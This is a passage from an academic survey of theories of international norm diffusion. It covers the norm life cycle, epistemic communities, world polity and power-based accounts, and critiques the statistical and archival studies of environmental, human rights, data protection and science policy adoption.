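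INGOs' access to official meetings is also poor evidence of influence. Jonas Tallberg and colleagues studied 50 intergovernmental organizations from 1950 to 2010 to find out why so many gave access to NGOs and other private groups. Protest and changing ideas about participation explained part of the trend, but the best explanation was that the groups were useful. The organizations tended to admit those that could deliver aid or monitor a treaty. An INGO may therefore be admitted because it carries out policies that governments have already chosen.

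### The life cycle of a norm

Finnemore and Sikkink try to explain how a demand from a few campaigners becomes something that nearly every government accepts. They divide the process into three stages, each with different actors and motives.

During *emergence*, norm entrepreneurs try to persuade governments. Henry Dunant, a Genevan businessman, saw the wounded at the battle of Solferino in 1859 and helped found what became the Red Cross. He and his colleagues had to convince commanders to stop treating captured medics as spoils of war. Norm entrepreneurs often act from empathy or conviction, but they also need an organization to work from. They can build their own or use an existing body such as the World Bank, whose other purposes affect what they can promote.

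The norm reaches a *tipping point* if enough states adopt it. Finnemore and Sikkink say this rarely happens before a third of all states have done so. Which states adopt it also matters. A state is critical if the norm can't achieve its purpose without it, so a country that neither made nor used landmines was not critical to banning them. A state can also be critical because of its moral standing, as South Africa was under Nelson Mandela. Not every critical state has to agree.

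The next stage is the *cascade*, in which governments adopt the norm faster and with less pressure from their own citizens. States that have already adopted it, together with INGOs and international organizations, praise those that follow and criticize those that don't. Governments respond because they want legitimacy at home and abroad and a sense of belonging, and because their leaders want to be well thought of. States that feel insecure about their standing should be the most eager to adopt the norm. In the final stage, *internalization*, officials stop debating the norm and follow it largely because of professional training and habit, as when army doctors treat wounded enemies without asking why.

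The paper's main example is women's suffrage. After the Seneca Falls convention of 1848, it took until 1930 for twenty states, about a third of the total, to give women the vote. None did so without strong pressure from a domestic movement. About 48 more states followed in the next twenty years, some without such pressure.

The change in pace fits the theory, but other things also changed after 1930. Japanese women gained the vote in 1945, under American occupation and after decades of campaigning at home. Newly independent states such as India and Israel let women vote from the start, as Meyer's school would predict. The "cascade" may therefore combine persuasion, coercion and the copying of a standard constitution.

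The tipping point is also hard to use for prediction. Finnemore and Sikkink acknowledge that nobody has explained why tipping occurs or how to predict it. For norms written into treaties, they suggest using the number of ratifications needed for entry into force as a rough guide, but negotiators choose that number. The Genocide Convention needed 20 ratifications and the treaty creating the International Criminal Court needed 60, which probably does not mean that the norm against genocide required a third as much support.

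E-International Relations' *Norm Evolution Theory and World Politics* contrasts this staged account with the view that norms spread as a kind of global culture. The two views differ on the first stage, where Finnemore and Sikkink think new norms are contested and often fail. They differ less on the last stage, because Finnemore and Sikkink credit Meyer's school with explaining norms that states already take for granted, and attribute the growing similarity among states to past norm cascades.

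### Powerful states and the experts they choose

In the power-based account, a norm spreads when leading states want it to, and experts are influential when their advice suits those states. Stephen Krasner argued this about communications technology in *Global Communications and National Power* (1991). States had to agree on radio frequencies to keep their signals from interfering, but many different allocations would have worked, and each favored some states over others. Engineers could explain why an agreement was necessary, but bargaining power did more to determine which allocation states chose. Satellites that photograph the earth required no such agreement. Poorer countries wanted a say over images of their territory, and the states with satellites went ahead without giving them one.

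Daniel Drezner extended the argument to economic regulation in *All Politics Is Global* (2007). He measures power by the size of a state's home market, which made the United States and the European Union the great powers of the time. If they agree on a standard, most other governments adopt it because their exporters would otherwise lose both markets. If they disagree, each gathers followers for its own standard, as happened with genetically modified food. If they disagree with each other and with most other states, the result may be what Drezner calls a "sham" standard, which governments endorse but nobody enforces. This is a rival explanation of decoupling, based on conflicting interests instead of weak capacity.

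Haas and the realists disagree most about whether a state knows its interests before experts advise it. If it does, leaders can pick advisers who already agree with them, and the experts only appear to have influence. If it doesn't, power alone can't explain the state's choice, because a powerful state still has to decide what to use its power for. Haas notes that even Krasner, a realist, accepts that shared beliefs helped developing countries cooperate. But a study in Haas's own collection, on economic planning after the Second World War, found that experts could agree only in areas away from political conflict.

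History provides some evidence against the power-based account. New Zealand, Australia and Finland adopted women's suffrage ten to twenty years before the United States and Britain. Petrova argues that the norms against landmines and cluster munitions took off because great powers opposed them, which left NGOs and sympathetic governments free to engineer a norm cascade themselves. A realist could answer that the United States, Russia and China have joined neither of the treaties banning these weapons, so the norms have not bound the states with the most military power. This is a good argument about how states behave, but it is weaker as an argument about how norms spread, since well over a hundred states accepted rules that the most powerful ones disliked.

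The power-based account can also become circular. A researcher who infers what a state wanted from what it later did will always find that the state got what it wanted. To avoid this, the researcher has to use earlier evidence of the state's interests, such as what its largest firms were asking for before experts or campaigners became involved.

### An invented rule for engineered microbes

Suppose that companies begin selling engineered microbes that fertilize crops, and some scientists fear the microbes could spread and damage wild soils. These scientists propose that no company may release a microbe outdoors until a government-approved laboratory has tested it. Of the world's 180 states, two large ones have the biggest markets and nearly all the companies, ten have small industries, and the other 168 have none. The theories lead to different expectations, but they cover depth less than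 adoption, so the last column is partly inference.

| Theory | Who adopts first | Why | How deeply |
|---|---|---|---|
| World polity | States with many ties to international organizations, including some with no industry | Responsible states are supposed to test dangerous products | Strategies and laboratories in many states, little enforcement in poor ones |
| Epistemic community | States where soil scientists advise ministers or run agencies, especially after an accident | Officials don't understand the risk and accept the scientists' account of it | Detailed law and real testing for as long as the scientists keep their posts |
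| Boomerang | States that have ignored worried farmers at home but depend on foreign aid or trade | Foreign governments and lenders press them at the request of INGOs | A law, enforced while outsiders are watching |
| Norm life cycle | States with strong domestic movements, then a rush after about 60 have joined, including some producers | Conviction among the early adopters, reputation among the later ones | Enforcement in early adopters, often only signatures in later ones until the norm becomes habit |
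| Power-based | One or both of the large states, then those that sell to them | Testing suits the large states, perhaps because their companies already do it | Enforcement where a large state insists on it, a sham standard if the two disagree with each other and with most other states |

Some results would fit several rows. If one of the large states legislated first, after hearing from its soil scientists, the case could support either Haas or Drezner. It would help to know whether the state's companies had wanted compulsory testing before the scientists gave their advice. If the companies had opposed the law and the scientists had designed it, the case would favor Haas.

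World polity theory predicts that testing laboratories will appear even in countries with nothing to test. Such laboratories would be harder to explain with most of the other theories. The power-based account could explain them only if a large state or a lender had asked for them, and the boomerang model only if somebody had campaigned for them.

The theories' predictions might differ most years later, if one large state repealed its law. On the power-based account, enforcement should then collapse in the countries that had followed that state. If the norm had become habit, as in the last stage of the life cycle, officials elsewhere would keep testing and expect the large state to justify the repeal. Haas would look at whether the scientists still ran the agencies. World polity theory suggests that most of the laboratories, including those that had never tested a microbe, would stay open.

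## Statistical studies of what states adopt and what they carry out

World polity theory predicts that, of two otherwise similar states, the one with more ties to INGOs will adopt a world model sooner. Sociologists have tested this on national parks, science ministries, environmental treaties and much else, and they usually find that states with more ties adopt earlier. It is harder to show that the ties cause earlier adoption. Fewer studies have examined whether governments kept their promises, and the results of those studies are more mixed.

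### How event-history analysis works

Event-history analysis takes into account when each country adopted a policy, such as founding an environment ministry. Each country enters the data once it is able to adopt the policy, which for a former colony usually means at independence. It stays "at risk" of adopting until it does so, and then drops out. A country that still has no ministry when the data end counts as having gone without one until then. Simply comparing countries that founded a ministry with the rest would ignore the timing, and would treat a country that acted a year after the data end as one that never acted.

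The method estimates the *hazard*, which is the rate at which countries that haven't yet adopted a policy do so at time t. A common form is:

h(t) = h0(t) exp(bX + cW)

Here X stands for domestic conditions such as income and democracy, and W for ties to INGOs, which researchers usually measure by counting the INGOs that have members in the country. The coefficients b and c measure how strongly each matters. The baseline hazard h0(t) is the same for all countries but can change over time, for example after a world conference. The main quantity of interest is the *hazard ratio*, exp(c), which is the factor by which one more unit of W multiplies the hazard, so a ratio of 1 means ties make no difference.

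Suppose the hazard of adopting a policy is 0.05 a year for countries with few ties. After ten years, about 39 percent of them will have adopted it (1 − exp(−0.05 × 10)). If countries with many ties have a hazard ratio of 1.5, their hazard is 0.075 and the share rises to about 53 percent. After forty years the shares are 86 and 95 percent. Even a real effect of this size would therefore mostly make countries adopt the policy sooner, since nearly all of them would eventually have adopted it anyway.

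Now suppose that INGOs have no influence at all, and that what matters is how open a country is to foreign trade and travel. Open countries have a hazard of 0.10 and closed ones 0.04, whatever their ties. But INGOs recruit more easily in open countries, so the two groups differ:

| | Open countries | Closed countries | Expected adoptions in year one | Hazard |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Many INGO ties | 35 | 25 | 4.5 | 0.075 |
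| Few INGO ties | 10 | 50 | 3.0 | 0.050 |

The hazard ratio in the first year is again 1.5. After ten years, 51 percent of the well-connected countries have adopted the policy, compared with 38 percent of the others, nearly the same as in the first example. Wealth could produce the same pattern if rich countries joined more INGOs and could better afford ministries.

A researcher who included openness in X would discover this if the measure of openness was good. If the measure misclassified one country in five, well-connected countries would still have a hazard 1.3 to 1.4 times as high as other countries that looked equally open. The real studies may have this problem, because GDP and trade figures are rough stand-ins for whatever makes a country easy for foreigners to work in.

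The method can also miss influence. An INGO that persuaded every government at once would raise the baseline h0(t) and leave c at zero. World polity theorists care about this rise because they think world culture reaches even poorly connected states. But the baseline also absorbs everything else that changed for all countries at once, such as oil prices and the end of the Cold War.

### Environmental policy and science ministries

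Frank (1999) examined ratifications of environmental treaties between 1900 and 1990 and found that states with dense connections to world society were the most likely to ratify them.

Frank, Hironaka and Schofer, in *The Nation-State and the Natural Environment over the Twentieth Century* (2000), extended the test to five kinds of event in countries around the world: creating national parks, opening local chapters of international environmental associations, joining intergovernmental environmental organizations, passing laws that require environmental impact assessments, and founding environment ministries. They proposed that these events were driven more by a worldwide redefinition of the state, which made protecting nature one of its basic duties, than by the usual explanation, that governments act when pollution gets bad and citizens become rich enough to mind.

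Their event-history models supported the second explanation. Countries took more of these steps as the principle became better established worldwide. The effect was strongest in countries with dense ties to world society and many "receptor sites," meaning domestic bodies, such as scientific institutes, that can pick up a world model and promote it. These results held after controlling for environmental degradation and affluence.

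Two of the five outcomes are weak tests, though. Chapters of international associations and memberships in intergovernmental organizations are themselves ties to world society, so it is not very surprising that countries with many such ties acquire more of them. Parks, assessment laws and ministries are better tests, because a country could in principle have any of them without foreign contacts. The worldwide part of the finding also has the problem of the baseline hazard. Many things besides environmental principles became better established over the twentieth century, and a variable that rises steadily for all countries will tend to predict anything else that rises steadily.

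In a critique published in the same journal issue, the sociologist Frederick Buttel objected that measures of this kind show little about whether anyone protects the environment, and that the theory leaves too little room for conflict, including environmental movements' struggles against governments and firms. The reply to Buttel defended environmentalism as a global institution that can matter over time even if governments carry out particular policies badly. Buttel was right about the measures, since having a law or a ministry doesn't show that a state enforces its rules. But his objection doesn't refute the narrower claim that ties predict adoption, and the reply amounted to a prediction about outcomes that later studies could check.

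Yong Suk Jang (2000) applied event-history analysis to ministries of science and technology founded between 1950 and 1990. Need explains these ministries less easily, because a country with few scientists has little for one to do. Jang found that links to world society helped predict foundings and that domestic need explained much less, which agrees with an earlier test by Martha Finnemore on 44 countries. But a country's links to world society include its links to UNESCO, which promoted science policy, so the statistical association can't distinguish a government that absorbed a general model from one that took advice from a visiting UNESCO official.

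Michaël Aklin and Johannes Urpelainen's later study of the spread of environment ministries between 1960 and 2009 gives domestic politics a larger role. According to PoliSciData's summary, *Democratic Transitions and Global Pressure Fuel Rise of Environmental Ministries*, international pressure interacts with domestic political change. In the notation above, the effect of W depends on X, so bX and cW do not simply add up. A new democratic government that is already reorganizing its ministries may adopt a world model that its predecessor ignored. If so, a hazard ratio averaged across all countries describes few of them well.

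### Rules for personal data and modified organisms

Laws on personal data have spread about as widely as environment ministries. Sweden passed the first national law in 1973, seventeen years before campaigners founded Privacy International. By early 2023, the legal scholar Graham Greenleaf had counted 162 countries with such laws. A model of this spread that included INGO ties would very likely show a hazard ratio above 1 for them, since European countries have many ties and legislated early.

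But European states also had legal reasons to act. The Council of Europe opened a data protection treaty for signature in 1981, and a 1995 directive required members of the European Union to legislate. The directive also restricted transfers of personal data to countries without adequate protection, which gave firms elsewhere a reason to want a similar law at home. Argentina passed one in 2000, and the EU recognized its protection as adequate in 2003. To isolate the effect of INGOs, a study would have to compare countries with equal exposure to European demand for data services. The strongest evidence for emulation would come from countries that legislated early with little such trade at stake. Cape Verde did so in 2001, but its law resembled that of Portugal, its former colonial ruler, so habit and a shared language may explain it better than INGO influence does.

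Christina Schneider and Johannes Urpelainen (2013) directly tested the influence of powerful states on ratification of the Cartagena Protocol on Biosafety. The protocol, which governments adopted in 2000, lets a country refuse imports of living genetically modified organisms as a precaution when the science is uncertain. The European Union supported it, and the United States, a major exporter of modified crops, opposed it. Schneider and Urpelainen reported that governments' relations with the two powers helped explain which countries ratified. Drezner's account of regulation would predict this result when the two largest markets disagree.

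Environmental INGOs also campaigned for the protocol, which more than 170 states have joined. A model that included states' INGO ties but omitted their relations with the EU and the United States could easily attribute to INGOs ratifications that resulted from European influence. The opposite error is also possible, because domestic campaigns partly shaped European governments' own position. Greenpeace and other groups had turned many European consumers against genetically modified food in the late 1990s, before the negotiations ended. INGOs may therefore have influenced ratifications in Africa or Asia through the EU, an effect that a coefficient on local INGO ties wouldn't capture.

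### What a count of ties measures

All these studies depend on W, which is a crude measure. Beckfield (2008), in *The Dual World Polity*, examined the equivalent measure for intergovernmental organizations, the number that a state belongs to. Differences between states in this number fell sharply after 1960 and were very low by 2000.

Beckfield objects that two states can belong to the same number of organizations without having any in common. He mapped the network for 1950 and 2000, linking states that belonged to the same organization and organizations that shared member states. The states were densely connected, but the organizations were only sparsely connected to one another, partly because so many are regional. The Arab League and the European Union, for instance, share no members. A state's economic rank and cultural bloc both predicted its place in the network, although world polity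 theorists expect them to make little difference to its ties.

The usual counts also give every membership equal weight, so belonging to the World Meteorological Organization would count as much as belonging to the European Union. Many studies left EU membership out of the total altogether, because the standard data set classified the EU as a "fund."

Beckfield's findings concern organizations of states, so they don't automatically apply to INGOs, but they do suggest how a coefficient on ties can mislead. If ties follow economic rank and region, W may reflect wealth, colonial history or the policies of neighbors. States in different regional organizations may also receive different advice, but a count of memberships treats them as equally exposed to a single world culture.

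Magnus Torfason and Paul Ingram (2010) used data on the level of democracy in the world's countries from 1815 to 2000 to test whether states became more like those with which they shared intergovernmental organizations. They did, and democratic partners had more influence than undemocratic ones. If this were only because states with shared memberships often resemble each other anyway, autocracies should have pulled their partners toward autocracy about as strongly. A worldwide drift toward democracy could still explain some of the imbalance. Torfason and Ingram attribute it to norms, arguing that the organizations pass information among members and interpret it in light of a world culture that favors democracy.

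This result supports the claim that norms spread through organizations. But it weakens the claim that INGOs are needed to spread them, because these organizations belong to what Cole calls the world polity, not to civil society.

### Governments that pay for NGOs

Governments may also have created many of the ties to INGOs. Reimann (2006), in *A View from the Top*, traces much of the growth of NGOs to states and intergovernmental organizations, which gave them money and access to official meetings. She faults most accounts for describing NGOs as a response from below to education, trade, better communications or the retreat of the state.

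She roughly estimates that outside funding for NGOs had reached $6–8 billion a year by the late 1990s. About $2 billion came from the UN system, $1.5 billion from the European Union, $2–3 billion from national aid agencies and the rest from foundations. Some of it paid for services, especially in relief work, and the UN refugee agency sometimes created local NGOs to carry out its programs. The World Bank reported that NGOs took part in 6 percent of its projects between 1973 and 1988, and in half by the late 1990s. UN bodies also paid for hundreds of NGOs from developing countries to attend world conferences. From the 1980s, donors treated support for NGOs as a norm in its own right and pressed other governments to accommodate them.

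In an event-history study, ties to international NGOs (INGOs) may appear to cause a government's policies when the government's own choices led to the ties. Suppose a government decides to work closely with UN agencies. Donors start paying local NGOs, and some of these join international federations, which raises the country's count of INGO ties. The same government soon founds the ministries that the agencies recommend. Because the ties rise first, a statistical model will attribute the ministries to them, even though the government's original decision produced both. Using last year's ties to predict this year's adoption doesn't help much, because the decision may be ten years old.

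Reimann's figures are strongest for relief and development, but most of the theory's cases come from other fields. A national chemical society that joins an international union rarely exists because of an aid agency. Reimann also describes the relation of NGOs to states and intergovernmental organizations as symbiotic, and doesn't claim that NGOs are powerless. A government can fund a group that later changes the government's mind. Still, her evidence means that researchers can't treat the number of INGO ties as a measure of outside pressure on the state.

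### Human rights promises and repression

The best-known test of what states carry out is *Human Rights in a Globalizing World* (Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui, 2005), which covers repression in 153 states between 1976 and 1999. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui graded each state every year on murder, torture, disappearances and political imprisonment, using annual reports by the US State Department and, secondarily, Amnesty International. The scale runs from 1, where terror extends to the whole population, to 5, where repression is rare. They tested whether the grade depended on how many of six core UN human rights treaties the state had ratified and how many international NGOs its citizens belonged to, controlling for income, trade, democracy, population and the previous year's grade.

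Since the outcome is a yearly grade and not a single event, they used ordered probit, a method for ranked categories. It places each state on a continuous underlying scale of respect for rights, which it estimates from the five grades. The coefficient for each INGO was 0.0003, meaning slightly better conduct, and for each treaty it was −0.069, meaning worse conduct. Both were statistically significant. The model gives these chances that an otherwise average state practices "widespread" repression, the middle grade:

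| | No treaties ratified | All six ratified |
|---|---|---|
| Democracy with no INGO ties | 21% | 33% |
| Democracy with strong INGO ties | 14% | 26% |
| Autocracy with no INGO ties | 32% | 46% |
| Autocracy with strong INGO ties | 24% | 37% |

Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui call this a "paradox of empty promises." The treaties offered no reward for good conduct and no means of punishing bad conduct, so governments could ratify them for show and sometimes use them as cover for abuses. Guatemala had ratified all six by 1992, yet its violations reached an extreme in 1994 and 1995. But ratification also made human rights harder to reject in principle, which INGOs could use to embarrass governments. Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui argue that this pressure worked whether or not a state had ratified.

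The claim that ratification goes with worse conduct is the weaker one. Treaty membership and reported repression both rose worldwide, so the association might only reflect two rising trends. In a model that left out past conduct, the treaty coefficient shrank to −0.034 and was no longer significant once the authors controlled for changes common to all countries in a given year. They also say they can't tell whether ratification encouraged repression or failed to stop repression that was already getting worse. The safer conclusion is that their data show no sign that ratification improved conduct.

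Hafner-Burton, Tsutsui and Meyer report in *International Human Rights Law and the Politics of Legitimation* that states with very bad human rights records ratify human rights treaties at rates similar to states with good ones. A researcher who only counted ratifications would conclude that the norm was widely accepted, but couldn't tell which states practise torture.

The grades themselves are a problem, because if observers look harder at a country after it signs a treaty, its conduct will seem to get worse. To check for this, Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui drew 15 countries at random, 14 of which had ratified the convention against torture, and counted the words on torture in the State Department's reports three years before ratification, in the year of ratification and three years after. They saw no systematic change, but the passage was longer three years after ratification than three years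 before in 11 of the 14 countries, and the average rose from about 256 words to 551. Longer passages may reflect worse abuse, as Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui think, or the State Department may have been writing more about every country by then. But the check doesn't rule out a change in scrutiny.

Christopher Fariss (2014) later argued that monitors had become stricter over the decades, looking for abuse in more places and counting more acts as abuse. When he allowed for this changing standard in his measurements, he found that respect for human rights had improved over time and that ratifying the convention against torture was associated with better conduct. He thus reversed the sign of one of the earlier paper's main results by changing how abuse was measured, without new information about what happened in any prison.

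The INGO coefficient was more consistent within the study, staying positive and significant in every model, including the one that removed worldwide changes. But it is so small that about 230 INGO memberships would be needed to offset the estimated harm from one treaty. A one-step difference in last year's grade predicted as much as about 4,900 memberships, well above the 3,127 held by the best-connected country. Because each year's conduct influences the next, small yearly effects could add up.

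The coefficient also doesn't show that human rights campaigners were responsible. The count covers INGOs of every kind, so a chess federation counts the same as Amnesty International. Governments also partly decide how many INGOs their citizens may join, and Hafner-Burton and Tsutsui write of repressive states that "allow their citizens to join" more of them. A ruler who has decided to loosen control may release prisoners and tolerate foreign associations in the same few years. Lagging the explanatory variables by one year, and then by several, gave similar results, but a lag can't remove a lasting difference between countries with tolerant rulers and countries without them.

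The study could also have understated the benefit of INGO ties. Evans, Schofer and Hironaka (2020) found that countries with strong organizational ties to the international community have more protests that reach international media, especially if the countries are less democratic. They think ties bring local movements resources and opportunities as well as attention. If ties also make arrests and beatings easier to see, well-connected governments will get worse grades than equally brutal governments with weaker ties.

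### Emissions, fertilizer and pesticides

Evan Schofer and Ann Hironaka (2005) took up Buttel's objection by studying emissions of carbon dioxide and of chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), the refrigerants and propellants that damage the ozone layer. They found that the growth of international environmental institutions was associated with better outcomes. In their view, a world norm changes practice when the institutions behind it are highly structured, persist over time, and reach into society at several levels, from ministries to local associations, so they didn't expect every norm to have such effects.

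These conditions make the theory testable. It implies that a norm backed by only one declaration and a single annual summit should change little. But CFCs are a favorable case for almost any theory. The Montreal Protocol of 1987 set binding limits, restricted trade with states outside the treaty and later paid for poorer countries to switch. A handful of companies made most of the chemicals, and the largest had substitutes in sight. Emissions might have fallen as fast with far fewer INGOs, although environmental groups helped turn American consumers against aerosol sprays in the 1970s. Carbon dioxide had none of these advantages, and world emissions kept growing, so any effect there can only have been to slow that growth.

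*Outcomes of Global Environmentalism* (2012) examined chemical fertilizers and pesticides, which millions of farmers use and governments cannot easily control. Countries that were better integrated into world culture used less of both overall. The effect varied with a country's zone in the world economy, from the dominant core to the dependent periphery, which supports Beckfield's view that position matters as well as the number of ties. The study used random-effects regression, which assumes that unmeasured differences between countries, such as soil or farm subsidies, are unrelated to integration into world culture. A critic of the theory would dispute that assumption.

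The studies link ties to world society with better conduct in several areas and give some indication of when the link holds. Money and trade penalties backed the CFC rules. In human rights, where the treaties had neither, ties to INGOs predicted a modest improvement, but ratification predicted none. The pattern for farm chemicals depended on a country's place in the world economy. None of the studies compared the same country with and without its INGOs, and all of them used data from decades in which liberal norms were mostly spreading.

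That last condition has changed. *Undercutting Environmentalism*, a conference paper presented in August 2026, reports a dramatic recent slowdown in environmental protection and attributes it to a shift in wider world society, with challenges from both its liberal and illiberal sides. The paper measures treaty ratifications, climate policies, solar power and greenhouse gas emissions, so it covers both what states promise and what they do. A slowdown tests the theory better than another decade of growth would, because explanations based on wealth or pollution predict that richer and hotter countries will do more. Other explanations remain possible, such as energy prices and the cost of the policies.

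### Mentioning a norm and adopting it

International organizations can also take up norms for show. In *Norm Adoption by International Organizations, 1980-2015*, Tallberg, Lundgren and colleagues (2018) tracked eight liberal norms through the decisions of 18 intergovernmental organizations. The norms included gender equality, sustainable development, debt relief and the "responsibility to protect," which holds that states must shield populations from atrocities. For each organization, they recorded when its main decision-making body first referred to a norm (recognition) and when it first devoted a full policy to it (adoption).

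Recognition was more common than full adoption and easier to bring about. It depended partly on how prominent a norm was in society at large. Organizations usually mentioned a norm before they adopted it, and some never went further, possibly because a mention was all they wanted. Organizations were more likely to fully adopt a norm when their member states were committed to liberal norms at home, when they shared members with organizations that had already adopted it, and when their rules gave influence to their own staff or access to NGOs and other private groups. The European Union, the United Nations and the Organization of American States adopted the most norms. The Arab Maghreb Union, the Shanghai Cooperation Organization and the Asia-Pacific Economic Cooperation forum adopted the fewest.

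The study has an advantage over histories of successful campaigns because it includes norms that many organizations did not take up. Sustainable development, good governance and gender equality did well by the stricter measure, while the responsibility to protect, democracy promotion and debt relief did badly. The stricter measure also makes the evidence on NGOs more persuasive, because NGO access seems to help at this deeper level, where commitments are less likely to be only for show. But democratic governments are more willing to give NGOs access and also favor liberal norms, so the apparent effect of access may partly reflect members' preferences. Tallberg and colleagues conclude that earlier research underestimated the importance of members.

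Even full adoption in this study means only a written policy, so the results can't show whether member governments changed what they did at home.

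## Archival studies of experts who taught states technology policy

Jang found with event-history models that well-connected states founded science ministries early, but such models can't show who suggested the idea. Letters, memoranda and draft laws sometimes can, and a few researchers have used them to follow one policy from the experts who designed it to the governments that adopted it.

### Science councils in countries with few scientists

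Finnemore (1993), in *International organizations as teachers of norms*, asked why so many states created bodies to plan and coordinate national research. Fourteen countries had one before 1955, and 89 did by 1975. Decolonization accounts for part of the increase, since United Nations membership grew from 60 at the start of 1955 to 144 at the end of 1975. But even as a share of UN membership, states with such a body rose from about a quarter to about three-fifths.

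Finnemore compared research spending, the number of scientists, income and defense spending in 44 countries at the time each founded its science policy office, and found no common level for any of them. This is evidence against the usual explanation, which is that governments create such an office when they need one. The need might arise once a country has many scientists and spends heavily on them, once its economy is rich enough to use their results, or once a military threat makes science important for defense. If need had driven the decision, countries should have acted at roughly similar levels of at least one of the four measures.

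The Congo founded its council in 1963, when it reported nine research scientists and spent 0.11 percent of its GDP on research. Cameroon followed in 1965, when it had eighty scientists. Both were poor, and neither spent much more than 2 percent of its national income on defense. The usual explanation fits earlier founders better. Britain, for example, created its Department of Scientific and Industrial Research during the First World War, after losing access to German dyes and optical glass.

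These figures are evidence against a fixed threshold of need, but a government might want a science council because it has only nine scientists. To answer that objection, Finnemore had to find out where the idea of a science council came from.

### How UNESCO promoted the model

She found much of the answer in UNESCO's archive in Paris. Scientists had lobbied for a place in the organization before it existed, and the physiologist Henry Dale persuaded its founding conference to make science a distinct part of UNESCO's work. The biochemist Joseph Needham became the first head of its science department. Petitjean writes in *The 'Periphery Principle'* that Needham wanted to link basic science to its applications and supported new forms of cooperation, such as international laboratories. In these years UNESCO mostly served scientists, by opening field offices and supporting the scientific unions,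 which are international associations of astronomers, geophysicists and other specialists.

UNESCO then began to advise governments. In the early 1950s it surveyed its members' national research councils and soon afterward held a meeting on the subject. In 1961 Pierre Auger, a physicist who had succeeded Needham, proposed an international service to advise governments on science policy. UNESCO held regional conferences, published directories and studies of national science bodies, and sent experts to countries that asked for them. The STEPS Centre, a British research center, describes a standard method in which one expert assessed the country on a short visit and a larger team later came to establish an agency and train its staff. UNESCO sent twenty planning missions in 1965 and 1966.

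The Lebanese file shows how closely UNESCO could be involved. In May 1961 Yvan de Hemptinne, an official in the science department, proposed an elaborate three-tier structure for Lebanese research, which his superiors made him simplify. René Maheu, UNESCO's head, wrote that the project mattered to him as an example. A Lebanese commission drafted its own law in November. UNESCO answered with three documents, all dated 8 February 1962: its own draft, comments on the Lebanese draft, and a text merging the two drafts. Lebanon founded its National Council for Scientific Research later that year.

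The file shows who wrote which text, but not whether Lebanon would have founded a council without UNESCO. The evidence from Tanzania is better on that point. A UNESCO consultant reported in 1967 that the draft constitution of a research council had been lying in the Ministry of Agriculture for about 14 months. He concluded that either few people were really interested or those who were had too little influence. If he was right, domestic demand can hardly explain why Tanzania founded its council in 1968.

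Even when local officials wrote the law themselves, nearly all of their texts cited a UNESCO regional conference, such as the one in Lagos in 1964, as the reason for writing it. Most also followed the conference's recommendations closely.

Finnemore warns that working in UNESCO's archive may have led her to overstate UNESCO's role. The archive holds many documents by national governments, but mainly those that reached UNESCO's headquarters in Paris. If a finance minister had wanted a science council for years and told only his colleagues, UNESCO's consultant might appear to have brought him the idea. She would have preferred to use archives in the capitals of countries with different levels of income and security, but this was not feasible.

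### Who wanted UNESCO to do this

Davis (1983), in *L'UNESCO et la promotion des politiques scientifiques nationales en Afrique sub-saharienne, 1960-1979*, had already studied the same program in Africa. He read about 45 mission reports, most of them on condition that he not quote them directly. Because he too relied largely on UNESCO's papers, his work doesn't remove the bias that Finnemore describes. But the minutes of UNESCO's Executive Board, which record what national delegates said, show that several powerful states were unenthusiastic.

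The American delegate argued that the OECD already had a science policy program. The British delegate doubted that sending survey teams to Asia and Africa would produce useful results, and the French delegate worried that UNESCO would neglect the International Council of Scientific Unions. The Soviet Union, the developing countries and UNESCO's officials supported the expansion. Their position strengthened when some governments proposed a new UN agency for science and technology, which would have competed with UNESCO. Maheu cited this threat when he asked for science to have the same priority as education, and the science budget rose by half. Little of the increase went to UNESCO's traditional work with scientists.

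The power-based account does not explain this history well, because the model spread even though the United States, which had the largest market in the world, opposed the program. An organization's defense of its own area of responsibility explains the spread better. World polity theory is compatible with this explanation, but it describes international organizations mainly as advisers with a general message and deals less with their budgets.

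This case is poor evidence that NGOs spread norms, because UNESCO, which taught states the policy, is an organization of states. The main scientific NGO had more to lose from the program than to gain. Individual scientists mattered more. They secured a place for science in UNESCO, ran its science department and served as consultants, as the deputy director of Britain's research department did in Lebanon in 1964. But they did this as UNESCO's employees or hired advisers. In Cole's terms, the model spread mainly through the world polity, with some help from world society.

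Davis's account is also relevant to Meyer and colleagues' remark that UNESCO had little success with science policy until experts tied science to national development. UNESCO did use that argument. One of its senior officials told the Lagos conference that political independence without scientific knowledge was as contradictory as a vegetarian tiger. But seventeen African states had joined UNESCO in 1960, and development aid was growing. UNESCO's promotion of science policy may have begun to work because the argument had improved, because there were new governments to hear it, or because aid was now available to governments that accepted it.

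Davis gives reasons to think aid money mattered. Aid agencies wanted governments to state their research priorities before they paid for research, and one mission told a government in its report that outside funding could grow if its science policy spelled out its aims. Donors also benefited. France still ran much of the research in its former colonies, and it could answer charges of neocolonialism more easily if the host government had formally asked for the work. A government with a handful of scientists might therefore have created a council to attract aid rather than because proper states had one. Finnemore's comparison of 44 countries can't distinguish these motives, since neither depends on a country having many scientists.

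Many of the new bodies existed only on paper. Davis thinks the ones that did more had firm support from a local authority, as in Senegal and Nigeria. UNESCO judged its missions by the organizational changes that followed and seldom studied whether the councils worked. The institutions spread widely, with UNESCO's help, but there is little sign that they changed much research.

### Scientists and the ozone layer

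In *Banning chlorofluorocarbons*, Haas (1992) makes a stronger claim for scientists acting without such an employer. In 1974 the chemists Mario Molina and Sherwood Rowland warned that CFCs could destroy the ozone that shields the earth from ultraviolet light. Haas argues that a community of atmospheric scientists and sympathetic policymakers gathered the evidence, took it to governments and manufacturers, and helped write the rules. Its members persuaded individuals and gained control of some decision-making channels. He argues that these efforts affected how soon and how strictly governments restricted CFCs.

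UCLouvain's *The epistemic community for the protection of the ozone layer* reproduces Haas's list of the community's members. The list includes Molina, Rowland and the NASA scientist Robert Watson, but also Richard Benedick of the State Department, who led the American negotiators. Counting the chief negotiator as a member makes the claim that the community influenced the American position partly true by definition. Haas could answer that Benedick, a career diplomat, had to learn the science from somebody, so the question is how he came to believe it.

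The rival explanation is that producers of ozone-depleting chemicals could sell substitutes instead. Falkner (2005), in *The Business of Ozone Layer Protection*, argues that companies had a central role because ozone depletion could be solved with technology. He accepts that regulation pushed companies to innovate, but thinks this view leaves out the power they had from controlling the technology. DuPont, the largest producer, said in 1986 that it could have substitutes in about five years if regulation created a market for them. Governments negotiating the Montreal Protocol the next year knew that a ban would not leave people without refrigerators.

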